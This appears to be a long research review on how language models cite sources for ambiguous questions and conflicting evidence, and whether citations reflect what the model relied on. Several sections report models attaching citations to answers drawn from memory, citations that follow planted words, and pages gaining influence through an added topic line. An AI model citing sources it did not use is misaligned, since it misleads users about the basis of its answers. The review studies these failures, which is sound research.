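AmbigQA-Cite is the only one of the five datasets whose questions have several right answers. In the other four, the stored answers usually include at least one falsehood that someone inserted. For example, when asked who gave the first in-person State of the Union address, the model reads one passage that names Woodrow Wilson as the 28th US president and a copy that names Angela Hunte instead. It must give both names to get full marks. For a question about a vaccine developed by a Chinese company, it must answer rabies, Ebola and Zika. Another question asks which team a basketball player joined after he left the Atlanta Hawks, and one of the three required answers is the Atlanta Hawks.

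Shaier and colleagues argue that users who see every answer with its source can judge for themselves. This has some merit because the web contains false pages, but the labels "Document 1" and "Document 2" give readers no basis for choosing, and few people would want Wilson and Hunte presented as equals. With conflict-aware examples, the largest Llama gave both stored answers to 88.3 percent of the DisentQA-DupliCite questions, but this mostly shows that it can spot the one difference between two copies of a passage.

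The evidence on questions that really have several answers therefore rests on AmbigQA-Cite, which is small. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 93 questions. If that is its size, the largest Llama improved from four questions to 33. That gain is far too large to be chance, but the 35.4 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points.

Another weakness is that Shaier and colleagues selected passages that contain an answer, which doesn't guarantee that the passages support it. The extract they print for Martin Savage describes him as an English actor who "appeared in both series" and doesn't mention Hodges. The rest of the passage may mention Hodges, but if it doesn't, a model that cites the passage for Savage gets full credit for a citation that would fail the AIS test.

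### A citation score of zero

Patel and Anand (2024), in *Factuality or Fiction?*, repeated the test in December 2024 with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using AmbigQA-Cite and the two DisentQA datasets. On AmbigQA-Cite, GPT-4o-mini gave both answers to 37.6 percent of questions with a standard prompt and 52.7 percent with a conflict-aware prompt. Claude gave both answers to 54.8 percent with the standard prompt and 61.3 percent with the conflict-aware one. Even with the standard prompt, Claude did much better than the largest Llama had with examples.

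Both models scored zero for citation accuracy on all three datasets, lower than Falcon-7B, even with the conflict-aware prompt. They scored zero because the automatic measure counts only citations that match a fixed string, not because they were unable to cite. When Patel and Anand read 20 of Claude's DisentQA-DupliCite answers, they put its citation accuracy at 55 percent, though with so few answers the margin of error is more than 20 points.

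The answer scores should also be treated with some caution. According to the scores, both models gave at least one right answer to every question, on every dataset and with both prompts. This is surprising for a measure that depends on exact wording, and it suggests that the scoring may have differed from the original.

### Complete lists, incomplete evidence

By 2026 the best models were very good at questions that call for a list. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, gave three models 71 questions from DeepSearchQA, 39 of which have a set of answers, and a fixed collection of 553 million documents to search. A reply counted as correct only if it contained every right answer and nothing else. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 90.1 percent of the questions correctly, while two smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, managed 38.0 and 39.4 percent. Counting incomplete but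 otherwise correct lists raises the smaller models' scores by about 15 points and Sol's by only 2.8, so omission is now a much bigger problem for the smaller models.

However, Sol's searches found supporting documents for only 75.7 percent of the reasoning steps. Sol answered 70.4 percent of the questions correctly without searching, so it probably drew on memory for some of its complete lists. In those cases the answer is complete but part of the evidence is missing, which is the reverse of the *Dad's Army* problem. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues measured what the agent retrieved, not what it cited, but a system can't properly cite a document it never found.

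Complete lists are also hard to support, because a citation beside each name doesn't show that nothing else belongs on the list. In the questions with sets or totals that Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues analysed, about 35 percent of the reasoning steps served to rule out a candidate. A reader checking a list of countries above some threshold would need evidence about the countries that just missed it, and no current citation score measures whether an answer includes that evidence.

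Long lists remain difficult for specialized search agents. *ScholarQuest* (2026) tests three agents that look for research papers. The best agent found 40.5 percent of the relevant papers when there were 5 to 25, and 27.8 percent when there were more than 150.

### Several readings are harder than long lists

DeepSearchQA excludes ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether a model notices a second reading. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 3,600 questions generated from a database of facts. Half of them contain a name that several things share. One asks which actors from the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award, but several films have that title. On average, an ambiguous question has 3.3 readings and about ten answers across them.

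| GPT-5 with a search tool | Precision | Recall | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous questions | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Ji and colleagues found that the answers GPT-5 gave were nearly always right, but on ambiguous questions it left out more than half of the correct answers. In 71 percent of its failures, some of the answers weren't in any document it had retrieved. Prompting the model to list the possible meanings before searching raised recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13. The researchers didn't score citations.

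Low recall here isn't always a fault. For example, one question is about the cast of *City of God*, and the stored answers cover both the famous 2002 film and a 2011 film with the same title. Most people who ask would mean the 2002 film, and might find the other a distraction.

For recent models that also cite, the closest evidence is from *CAGE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ASQA with five documents per question. *CAGE* also tested adding a smaller model that first maps each answer to the documents that support it. The larger model then writes one sentence for each answer and cites those documents. With two answers and five documents, there are (2⁵ − 1)² = 961 ways to give each answer at least one citation, and the map fixes one of them before the larger model starts writing.

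| Model | Correctness | Citation score | Facts without support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.5 with map | 61.4 | 92.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 73.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with map | 65.3 | 94.5 | 5.8 |

The correctness figures aren't comparable with ALCE's, because they account for whether the documents contain enough to answer the question. The citation score uses the same entailment model as ALCE, and without the map both language models score close to ChatGPT's 2023 result. More than a third of the facts they stated had no support in the five documents. Many of those facts may be true, since a model's training data can cover a reading of the question that the search missed.

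The map nearly eliminates unsupported facts, but correctness drops by about five points. The smaller model lost supporting evidence in an average of 15.4 percent of cases across the datasets, which left the writer little chance of including the answer. So better citations still came with more omissions in 2026, as they often had in 2023.

Leading models can now give complete answers to many questions that define exactly what belongs in a list of answers. They do worse on questions that can be read in several ways, though GPT-5 dates from 2025 and newer models may do better. AmbigQA-Cite was designed to measure whether each reading gets its own answer with its own source, but none of these newer tests measures this.

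### List the answers or ask the user?

A system can avoid the problem by asking what the user means. In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) prefer this approach because, they argue, there are often too many valid answers to list, and picking one may miss the user's intention. Once the user specifies the film, the *Dad's Army* question has one answer and the system needs only one source.

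They trained models to recognize when to ask. The model first rewrites the question in a more specific form, and the researchers measure how much this reduces its uncertainty:

information gain = H(question) − H(rewritten question)

where H is the model's average uncertainty about each token. A large gain suggests that the model knows of several meanings, so the question becomes a training example in which the right response is a request for clarification. On one dataset of deliberately blurred trivia questions, a version of Mistral trained this way reached an F1 score of 83.5 on the ambiguous questions, compared with 76.4 for one trained on human labels. On questions whose answer depends on an unstated place, the two versions were about equal, at roughly 42.

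Without such training, models rarely ask clarifying questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in conversations of up to ten turns with a simulated user, without telling the models that the question was ambiguous. They tended to answer in the first turn, often based on a wrong assumption about what the user meant.

Giving a model retrieved passages doesn't solve this either. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they raised average accuracy from 54 to 67 percent on clear questions but only from 46 to 55 percent on ambiguous ones. The passages can supply facts about both wardens, but they can't show which one the user means.

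## What happens when the sources disagree?

The two documents about Warden Hodges name different actors, but both are right. Other sources do contradict each other. Under AIS, a statement and its contradiction can both be attributable, so attribution alone doesn't determine which one a system should write. In RARR, the system that adds sources to finished text, the order of the evidence can determine the choice.

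### RARR with two contradictory snippets

RARR compares the text with one snippet at a time and corrects the text whenever the two disagree. Gao and colleagues discuss a passage about peaches for which one kind of search found an article naming California as the top producer, and another found a newer article naming South Carolina. A single run could find both. RARR keeps only the best snippet for each question, but it pools questions from three rounds, so two differently worded questions about the leading state could each bring in one of the articles.

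| | California article first | South Carolina article first |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | California | California |
| After the first snippet | agreement, so still California | disagreement, so South Carolina |
| After the second snippet | disagreement, so South Carolina | disagreement, so California again |

If PaLM makes no mistakes, the final text matches the last relevant snippet. RARR works through the snippets in the order of its questions, regardless of how recent or reliable the pages are. If four articles named South Carolina and a fifth, processed last, named California, the final text would name California.

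Either version can look well supported. RARR picks the snippets for its attribution report by their relevance to the questions, not by whether they agree with the final text, so both articles can appear there. The automatic score then uses only the best snippet for each sentence:

Attr_auto(y, A) = average, over the sentences s in y, of the highest NLI(e, s) among the snippets e in A

Here NLI(e, s) is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that snippet e entails sentence s. If that probability is 0.95 for one article and 0.02 for the other, the sentence scores 0.95, and the contradiction has no effect. The run that ends with California even gets the better combined score, because its final text is identical to the original and so gets a perfect preservation score.

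Gao and colleagues call this definition of attribution "permissive" and expect conflicts to arise easily when claims are subjective or imprecise. The peach claim is objective and precise, but it went out of date. Under their stricter alternative, which allows no contradicting source, both versions of the sentence would fail. That would be safer, but a single wrong page would make a true sentence unattributable. Developers can also restrict RARR's search to a collection that the user trusts, which removes some of the wrong pages but doesn't help when trusted sources disagree.

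### Five kinds of disagreement

Whether a contradicting page should count depends on why it contradicts the others. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, distinguish five situations and give each its own appropriate response. Their benchmark, CONFLICTS, contains 458 queries:

| Category | Example | Appropriate response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The *Titanic* set sail on "10 April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt | 161 |
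| Complementary information | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Pages differ on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes | Describe the debate and summarize each view neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | Pages count 35, 37 or 38 countries with same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful | 62 |
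| Misinformation | One page gives the wrong release date for a season of *Prison Break* | Ignore the wrong page | 5 |

Ambiguous questions fall under the category of complementary information. Annotators distinguished this category from conflicting opinions by considering whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources at once.

The queries come from existing datasets whose questions tend to produce conflicts, so the proportions don't show how often sources disagree in ordinary searches. Each query comes with about nine Google results. The short previews of these results were not enough to classify the queries. For "When did Toyota first come?", the previews gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these dates referred to different events. Cattan and colleagues therefore extracted a longer passage from each page. Two annotators with linguistic training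 labelled each query independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines keep most such pages out of the top ten. This is too few for the benchmark to measure how well models deal with misinformation.

The models had to answer each query with citations. One score, factual grounding, is the share of factual sentences that the retrieved pages support. Another is the share of responses that suit the category. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, scored 96.2 percent for grounding over the whole benchmark, but it responded appropriately to conflicting opinions only 36.2 percent of the time. These are its scores for appropriate responses:

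| Category | Answers directly (%) | Classifies the conflict first (%) | Given the right category (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

When the model mishandled conflicting opinions, it gave only one viewpoint or strongly favored one. Every sentence of such an answer can still have a sound citation, which is why the two scores can differ so much.

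Classifying the conflict before answering raised the score for conflicting opinions to 73.3 percent, a gain of about 43 queries. The score fell by about six queries where the sources agreed, because the model sometimes hedged unnecessarily. The model did better still when it was given the correct category, so it can write a balanced answer but often fails to recognize when one is needed. Even the best classifier in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the category correctly only 65.3 percent of the time.

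The scores for appropriate responses come from a language model, which matched human judgments on 89 percent of a sample of 100. Its prompt contains the query, the category and the response, but not the retrieved pages. The model can therefore check whether an answer presents a debate, but not whether it represents the two sides fairly.

### Which page does a model follow?

In an earlier study, *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) looked for what it is about the pages that leads a model to take one side. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google separately for pages supporting each answer. The resulting dataset, ConflictingQA, also supplied some of the queries in CONFLICTS.

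The models read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to pick an answer. For each paragraph p, the researchers computed

win rate of p = comparisons in which the model gave p's answer / all comparisons of p with opposing paragraphs

The test paired each paragraph with at least five opposing paragraphs and presented each pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position in the prompt. The Llama 2 version of the dataset has 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

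Paragraphs that closely matched the question had higher win rates with every model except GPT-4. To test whether relevance was the cause, Wan and colleagues edited the paragraphs. Adding a line at the top saying that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone made no difference or lowered the win rate, although earlier studies had found that people take these features as signs of credibility.

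Preferring relevant pages is reasonable, since a paragraph that addresses the question directly is often the most useful one. But a line announcing the topic adds no evidence, and a website's owner could add one to every page. The models in the experiment saw no web addresses or publication dates, so they had little else to judge by, and they couldn't answer that the evidence was mixed. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result describes older systems and may not hold for current ones.

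### Counting contradictions

RARR's score ignores contradicting snippets, and ALCE's citation scores look only at the passages that an answer cites. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a measure that counts the evidence on both sides. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. With D⁺ as the set of supporting documents and D⁻ as the set of contradicting ones, the two scores are

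CS-C = claims in conflict / all claims

CS-R = average, over the claims, of |D⁻| / (|D⁺| + |D⁻|)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. Suppose an answer makes two claims. Nine documents support the first claim and one contradicts it. Five documents support the second and none contradict it. CS-C is then 1/2 = 0.5, and CS-R is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

Acknowledging the disagreement can lower an answer's score, because a document counts as support even if it supports only part of a claim. In one example, the search engine Perplexity answered that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone, although some of the pages it had retrieved listed exceptions. The pages that list exceptions and the pages that don't would both count as support for a claim that vaccination is recommended for most people but not for those with severe allergies.

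Liu and colleagues first tested whether the method can detect conflicts, and it correctly classified 93 percent of 2,293 examples from existing datasets. They then had three models write short reports from contradictory pages on 100 contentious topics. GPT-5.4-Mini's CS-C was 0.513 with a plain prompt, 0.504 when the prompt asked it to hedge, and 0.502 when the prompt gave detailed rules on attributing and acknowledging disagreement. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules worsened the score from 0.539 with the plain prompt to 0.558.

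The measure itself may partly explain the result. The researchers suspect that the detailed rules led models to write separate claims of the form "A reports X" and "B reports Y". Each claim gives only one side, so the program may count both as conflicts even when the whole report is balanced. If so, ConflictScore penalizes the format that Shaier and colleagues had recommended for conflicting documents, in which each answer has its own source.

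The conflict labels were more useful as feedback. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA using ten search results, received a report of the conflicts, and answered again. The program found conflicts for 221 questions, 50 of which the model had first answered wrongly. On the second attempt, the model corrected 37 of those 50 answers but changed five right answers to wrong ones. Overall accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.0 percent, though a prompt that asked the model to use the evidence more carefully, without a conflict report, reached 86.8 percent.

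One of the spoiled answers was about chewing gum in Singapore. An unspecified model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, but changed its answer to match several apparently authoritative pages stating that chewing it is illegal too.

### Building disagreement into the process

Models respond better after classifying a conflict, so Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained them to do so every time in *From Evidence to Judgment*. Before answering, the model writes a structured trace. For each document, the trace records whether it supports an answer fully, partly or not at all, along with the main fact and the quality of the source. The trace also assigns the whole set of documents to one of the five categories from CONFLICTS. The model then writes a cited answer, or declines to answer if the evidence is insufficient.

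They fine-tuned four open models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others. The models improved most at declining to answer when the documents couldn't support an answer. No untuned model had an F1 score above 0.429 on this task, and every fine-tuned model reached at least 0.826, whether the prompt had 1,965 words or 40. This skill is useful when evidence is missing, but it doesn't cover cases where the sources contradict each other.

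The improvement in handling conflicts was much smaller. Scores for whether a response suited its category rose in seven of eight published comparisons, with an average gain of about 0.05 across all eight. That figure is uncertain because the automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on this measure (a kappa of 0.41). Training also didn't consistently help the models correctly answer questions with only one right answer.

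A model that reads all the documents and writes a summary in one step tends to merge conflicting reports into a single version. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, tries to prevent this by finding the conflicts before any writing begins:

1. A language model breaks each document into single claims and copies out a quotation for each. A program locates the quotation in the document and drops the claim if it can't.
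2. The program groups claims that mean the same thing. An entailment model has to confirm each match in both directions, because a similarity search treats "30 killed" and "47 killed" as nearly the same.
3. The entailment model looks for contradictions between groups, and the program links the groups that contradict each other.
4. A language model writes the summary from selected groups. Every sentence must end with the labels of its groups, which lead back to the quotations.
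5. Another program checks the sentences against the quotations and repairs or removes the ones that fail.

In a test on 245 news stories, this system reported 61 percent of the conflicts between sources. A model that wrote the summary in one step reported 18 percent and usually gave one figure as if the sources agreed. Slobodkin and colleagues' method, which selects evidence before writing but doesn't look for contradictions, reported 22 percent. So a system has to compare the sources with each other, not just choose them before writing.

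The system still missed almost two in five conflicts, and it costs about eight times as much as writing the summary in one step. Guan recommends it for legal, medical and similar work, where someone will check the claims. When it found a conflict in these tests, it always gave both sides. That works when two news agencies report different casualty figures, but if one figure is just older, the summary may present it as an alternative to the new one.

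### Rewarding a model for using its sources well

Most training for search agents rewards a correct final answer, whatever evidence the agent used. Suppose four answers correctly give the year 1945. One cites two independent sources, and another cites three pages that all copied the same report. A third ignores a retrieved page that gives a different year, and a fourth cites that page as support for 1945. A reward based only on the final answer would be the same for all four. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example.

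Their alternative puts an answer through a series of checks and stops at the first failure. An answer that fails the first check gets the label 1, and one that passes them all gets 7. They trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to apply the checks. On 1,160 test cases it gave the right label 83.9 percent of the time. They then used its labels as the only reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from documents that had already been retrieved. A separate, larger model labelled 512 answers from before and after this training:

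| Label | What the answer fails to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cite a relevant document | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | cite several sources for its main claim | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | cite independent sources | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | notice a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | attribute the disagreement to its sources or, where sources agree, summarize them accurately | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | weigh the sources by authority, date and consistency | 20 | 33 |
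| 7 | nothing (passes every check) | 25 | 50 |

The average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19 after training, mostly because far fewer answers failed to cite a relevant document. More answers missed a conflict between sources, because more got as far as that check. Among the answers that reached it, 39 percent missed a conflict before training and 35 percent did after, a difference that could be chance. Twice as many answers passed every check after training, but that was still only one in ten.

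Zhao and colleagues also checked 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by Tencent, that had already passed a test of the final answer. Yuanbao missed a conflict among the retrieved pages in 12.5 percent of them. This probably understates the problem, because 112 answers failed earlier checks and were never checked for missed conflicts. Among the other 144, the share was 22 percent. Another 33.2 percent of all 256 answers cited several pages that didn't provide independent support, usually because they went back to the same original source.

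### Should an answer present every side?

These systems reflect different views of what a good answer should do. Guan's summaries give both sides of every conflict, as Shaier and colleagues recommended. Zhao and colleagues want the system to weigh the sources by quality and then decide between them. A third approach is to choose the claim with the most support.

The best argument for presenting every side is that readers can't correct for omissions they don't know about. Nakano and colleagues worried about this in 2021 because WebGPT's training could reward persuasive but selective quotations. Wan and colleagues add that people differ in which websites they find credible and may not want a model to choose for them. On questions of value, such as whether people are fundamentally good, more evidence may never settle the matter, so a neutral account of the views is about the most a system can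 offer.

On questions of fact, presenting every side can give a weakly supported view the same standing as a well-supported one. This false balance leads readers to think a settled question is open, and citations make it worse because each side appears to have a source. In the *Prison Break* example from CONFLICTS, one response gave both the true release date and a false one, each with an accurate citation. Cattan and colleagues rightly count this as a failure. The same mistake about a vaccine or a medicine could harm people.

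Their rules don't fully prevent false balance, though. They call for a neutral summary of conflicting opinions, a category that also covers contradictory research and includes "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" among its examples. If 20 good trials favoured the drug and one poor trial didn't, a summary that gave each side a paragraph would be neutral in tone but misleading. The judge isn't given the pages, so it might well accept that summary.

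The test material can also make a question look more evenly contested than it is. For ConflictingQA, the researchers searched for each answer separately and kept questions for which they found pages on both sides. Almost any claim has a few web pages against it, so finding some reveals little about the balance of evidence. A model trained on such material could learn to report a debate whenever sources disagree, even when the evidence strongly favors one side.

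ConflictScore has a related weakness. If an answer states that some sources support a treatment and others don't, every document supports at least part of that claim. The answer can therefore get a perfect score of zero whether the documents divide nine to one or five to five. An answer that agrees with the nine gets a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 0.1, so both scores favour the vague answer, even when nine good studies oppose one unreliable page. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they treat all sources as equal, even conspiracy websites. In a small experiment, they had a model rate the trustworthiness of the documents first, but this raised accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

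Going with the best-supported claim avoids this vagueness, but counting pages is a poor way to find it. Many pages copy one another, as the audit of Yuanbao showed, and the majority can be wrong, as it was about chewing gum. Adding more sources doesn't reliably fix this. Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, built a fact-checking system that searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for both a claim and its negation. On LIAR, a set of political claims, all five language models they tested were 9 to 12 percentage points less accurate with the merged evidence than with Google's alone. PubMed contains little about most political claims, so the extra material was probably a distraction. On another set of disputed claims, merging helped some models a lot and made almost no difference to others.

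Searching for the opposite of a claim is a sensible way to avoid one-sided evidence, but the opposite can be worded wrongly. One example in the same work turns "5% of perinatal mortality is due to low birth weight" into the statement that 95% is not. This only restates the original claim, so the search would not target opposing evidence.

Weighing sources by quality is the best of the three approaches for factual questions, because it can give a single strong study more weight than a hundred copies of a rumour. But someone has to define quality. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, each document comes labelled with an authority level, so the model doesn't have to work out which sources to trust. Mishra and colleagues base their source-quality label on the web address and warn that it doesn't rank publishers by credibility.

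The aspartame question shows why a fixed ranking isn't enough. One ConflictingQA page that favours "no" is a Reuters report, which most rankings would place high. Much of the criticism it quotes comes from trade associations for sweeteners and soft drinks, which have an interest in the answer. According to the same report, regulators around the world have authorized aspartame after reviewing the evidence, which is a much stronger reason to accept "no". A page on the other side describes a large observational study that found a 13 percent higher risk of cancer among heavy consumers of artificial sweeteners, but such a study can't prove that sweeteners were the cause.

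A useful answer would report the association, explain its limits, give the regulators' position and identify the industry groups as such. It would not give both sides equal weight, and the reader could check each part. Most of the scores described here can't distinguish that answer from one that merely states that experts disagree. The check on weighing sources by Zhao and colleagues comes closest, but it applies only to answers that acknowledge a conflict. Even after training, at most 83 of the 512 answers in their experiment qualified for it.

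## Does a citation show what the model relied on?

An answer can give its sources appropriate weight and cite each one accurately without depending on any of them, because the model may have learned the answer during training. Most of the scores described so far compare a claim with the text of a source, so they can't show whether the model relied on that source.

### Supported but not used

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. A user asks for the capital of Germany. The model receives one document stating that the capital is Berlin and another about Berlin's nightlife, and it answers "Berlin" and cites the first. The citation is correct, because the document supports the claim. But the model probably learned this fact in training. If it answered from memory and then picked a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful.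 Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The answer is the same either way, so a reader can't tell from it whether the model relied on the document or on memory.

By their definition, a citation is faithful if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Other researchers use the word differently, such as Chaganti, who calls a citation faithful if the source supports the claim, which this report calls correctness. Post-hoc systems such as RARR are unfaithful by design because they attach sources to text that already exists. A model that cites as it writes may cite faithfully, but it isn't guaranteed to.

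Researchers can test two consequences of the definition. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its statement or draw on something else. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

### Planting words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant additions change the citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. It received questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The test had three steps:

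1. The model answers and attaches citations to short phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor Penguin".
2. The researchers copy one of these phrases to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document in its context, and the researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

A document that merely ends with the words "Emperor Penguin" doesn't show that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin, so there is no good reason for the model to cite it.

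| Document that received the phrase | Test cases | Model cited it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12 |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57 |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55 |

In up to 57 percent of cases, the model cited a document that Wallat and colleagues had altered to attract a citation. They summarize this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, but it doesn't mean that 57 percent of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

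The percentages also seem to leave out the 30 to 37 percent of cases in which the phrase didn't reappear in the new answer. For random documents, the 12 percent is 116 of 936 cases, although the researchers had built 1,344. The low percentage suggests that Command R+ did more than match words, since it usually ignored the phrase in a document about something else.

### Adding a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their prompt required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the model's answer into a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. They then reran the model and checked whether the matching sentence in the new answer cited the altered passage.

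In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. As a control, Khan and Bhuyan therefore considered the same context without the words and subtracted:

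attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the test, the control rate must be zero. Removing the words restores the original context, and the model always picks its most probable token, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that sentence. In the version that swapped in a passage from another question, the control rate had to be measured, and it was tiny (17 of 7,625 cases).

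The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these passages before planting and 79 to 90 percent of them afterward, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the attributable rate is negative.

In the main version, the model's citation moved to the altered passage in 14.0 percent of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, all of which draw on Wikipedia. The rate was 2.9 percent on RAGTruth, which uses other web text and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined total is 145 of 1,123, closer to one in eight. Like the 57 percent, these rates measure how often planted words attract citations, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

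Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the passage with the planted words could count as following instructions, because the passage does contain those words and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. They haven't checked the cases by hand to see how often this applies. A moved citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model could have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then chosen its citation by matching words. The test does show that a citation can depend on where the words of an answer appear, even when a better source is available.

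### Training on right answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training mainly rewarded an agent when a program found that its final answer matched the reference. These are the rates at which planted words attracted the citation:

| Dataset | Base model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
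|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was measurably more faithful than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was less faithful. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The result is unsurprising, since an agent got its full reward whichever passage it cited.

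The agents had to work from five fixed passages, although they were trained to search for their own. That may explain why Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model. Because of this difference, the rates don't cover quite the same questions. Khan and Bhuyan suggest planting words during training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows them. Most of the citation rewards described earlier depend on whether the source supports the claim, which it can do even if the model didn't use it.

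### Why the two estimates differ

Part of the gap between 57 and 14 percent comes from which cases each group counted. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the planted words didn't reappear in the answer. With nothing planted, the four words reappeared in 60 to 74 percent of answers. If the share was similar after planting, leaving out the cases in which they didn't reappear would raise the 14 percent to about 23 percent at most. Counting a citation anywhere in the answer, instead of only in the matching sentence, raises the 14 percent to 17.8 percent. The control doesn't contribute to the gap, because it is zero in the version of the test that produced the 14 percent.

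The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can add the altered document and keep the original, whereas for Qwen the wrong citation had to replace the right one. The text planted for Command R+ was a complete phrase of the kind that model attaches citations to, while the text planted for Qwen was often a fragment. The models also differ in size and training. Neither group ran both designs on the same model, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap each cause explains.

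### Answers from memory that carry citations

*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes an experiment that changed facts in the passages instead of adding words. The researchers replaced a value wherever it appeared, so if the model still gave the old value, it must have answered from memory.

In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of these remembered claims carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages. Remembered claims made up 8 to 20 percent of the claims counted for each model. Every citation on them pointed to a passage that gave a different value, so an ordinary check of whether the passage supports the claim would catch the mismatch. If the passages had not been altered, many of the same claims would have matched them and passed the check.

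Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model to find what triggers a citation. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the same question twice, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

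The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved in citing by 20 percent, the model supplied more than 90 percent of the citations it had missed, and its answers hardly changed.

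This fits the cartoon example, in which a few matching words were enough. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that citing may be a separate process that runs alongside answering. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't trace how the model produces its answers. Their evidence also comes from one small model and mostly from prompts with a single document.

### ContextCite: removing parts of the context

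ContextCite doesn't use the citations that a model writes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reasoned that if a model relied on a sentence, removing that sentence should make its statement less likely. This is contributive attribution applied to the text in front of the model instead of to its training data. The method has four steps:

1. A program removes a random selection of sentences from the context, each with a probability of one half, and computes how likely the model now is to write the same statement. It usually does this at least 32 times.
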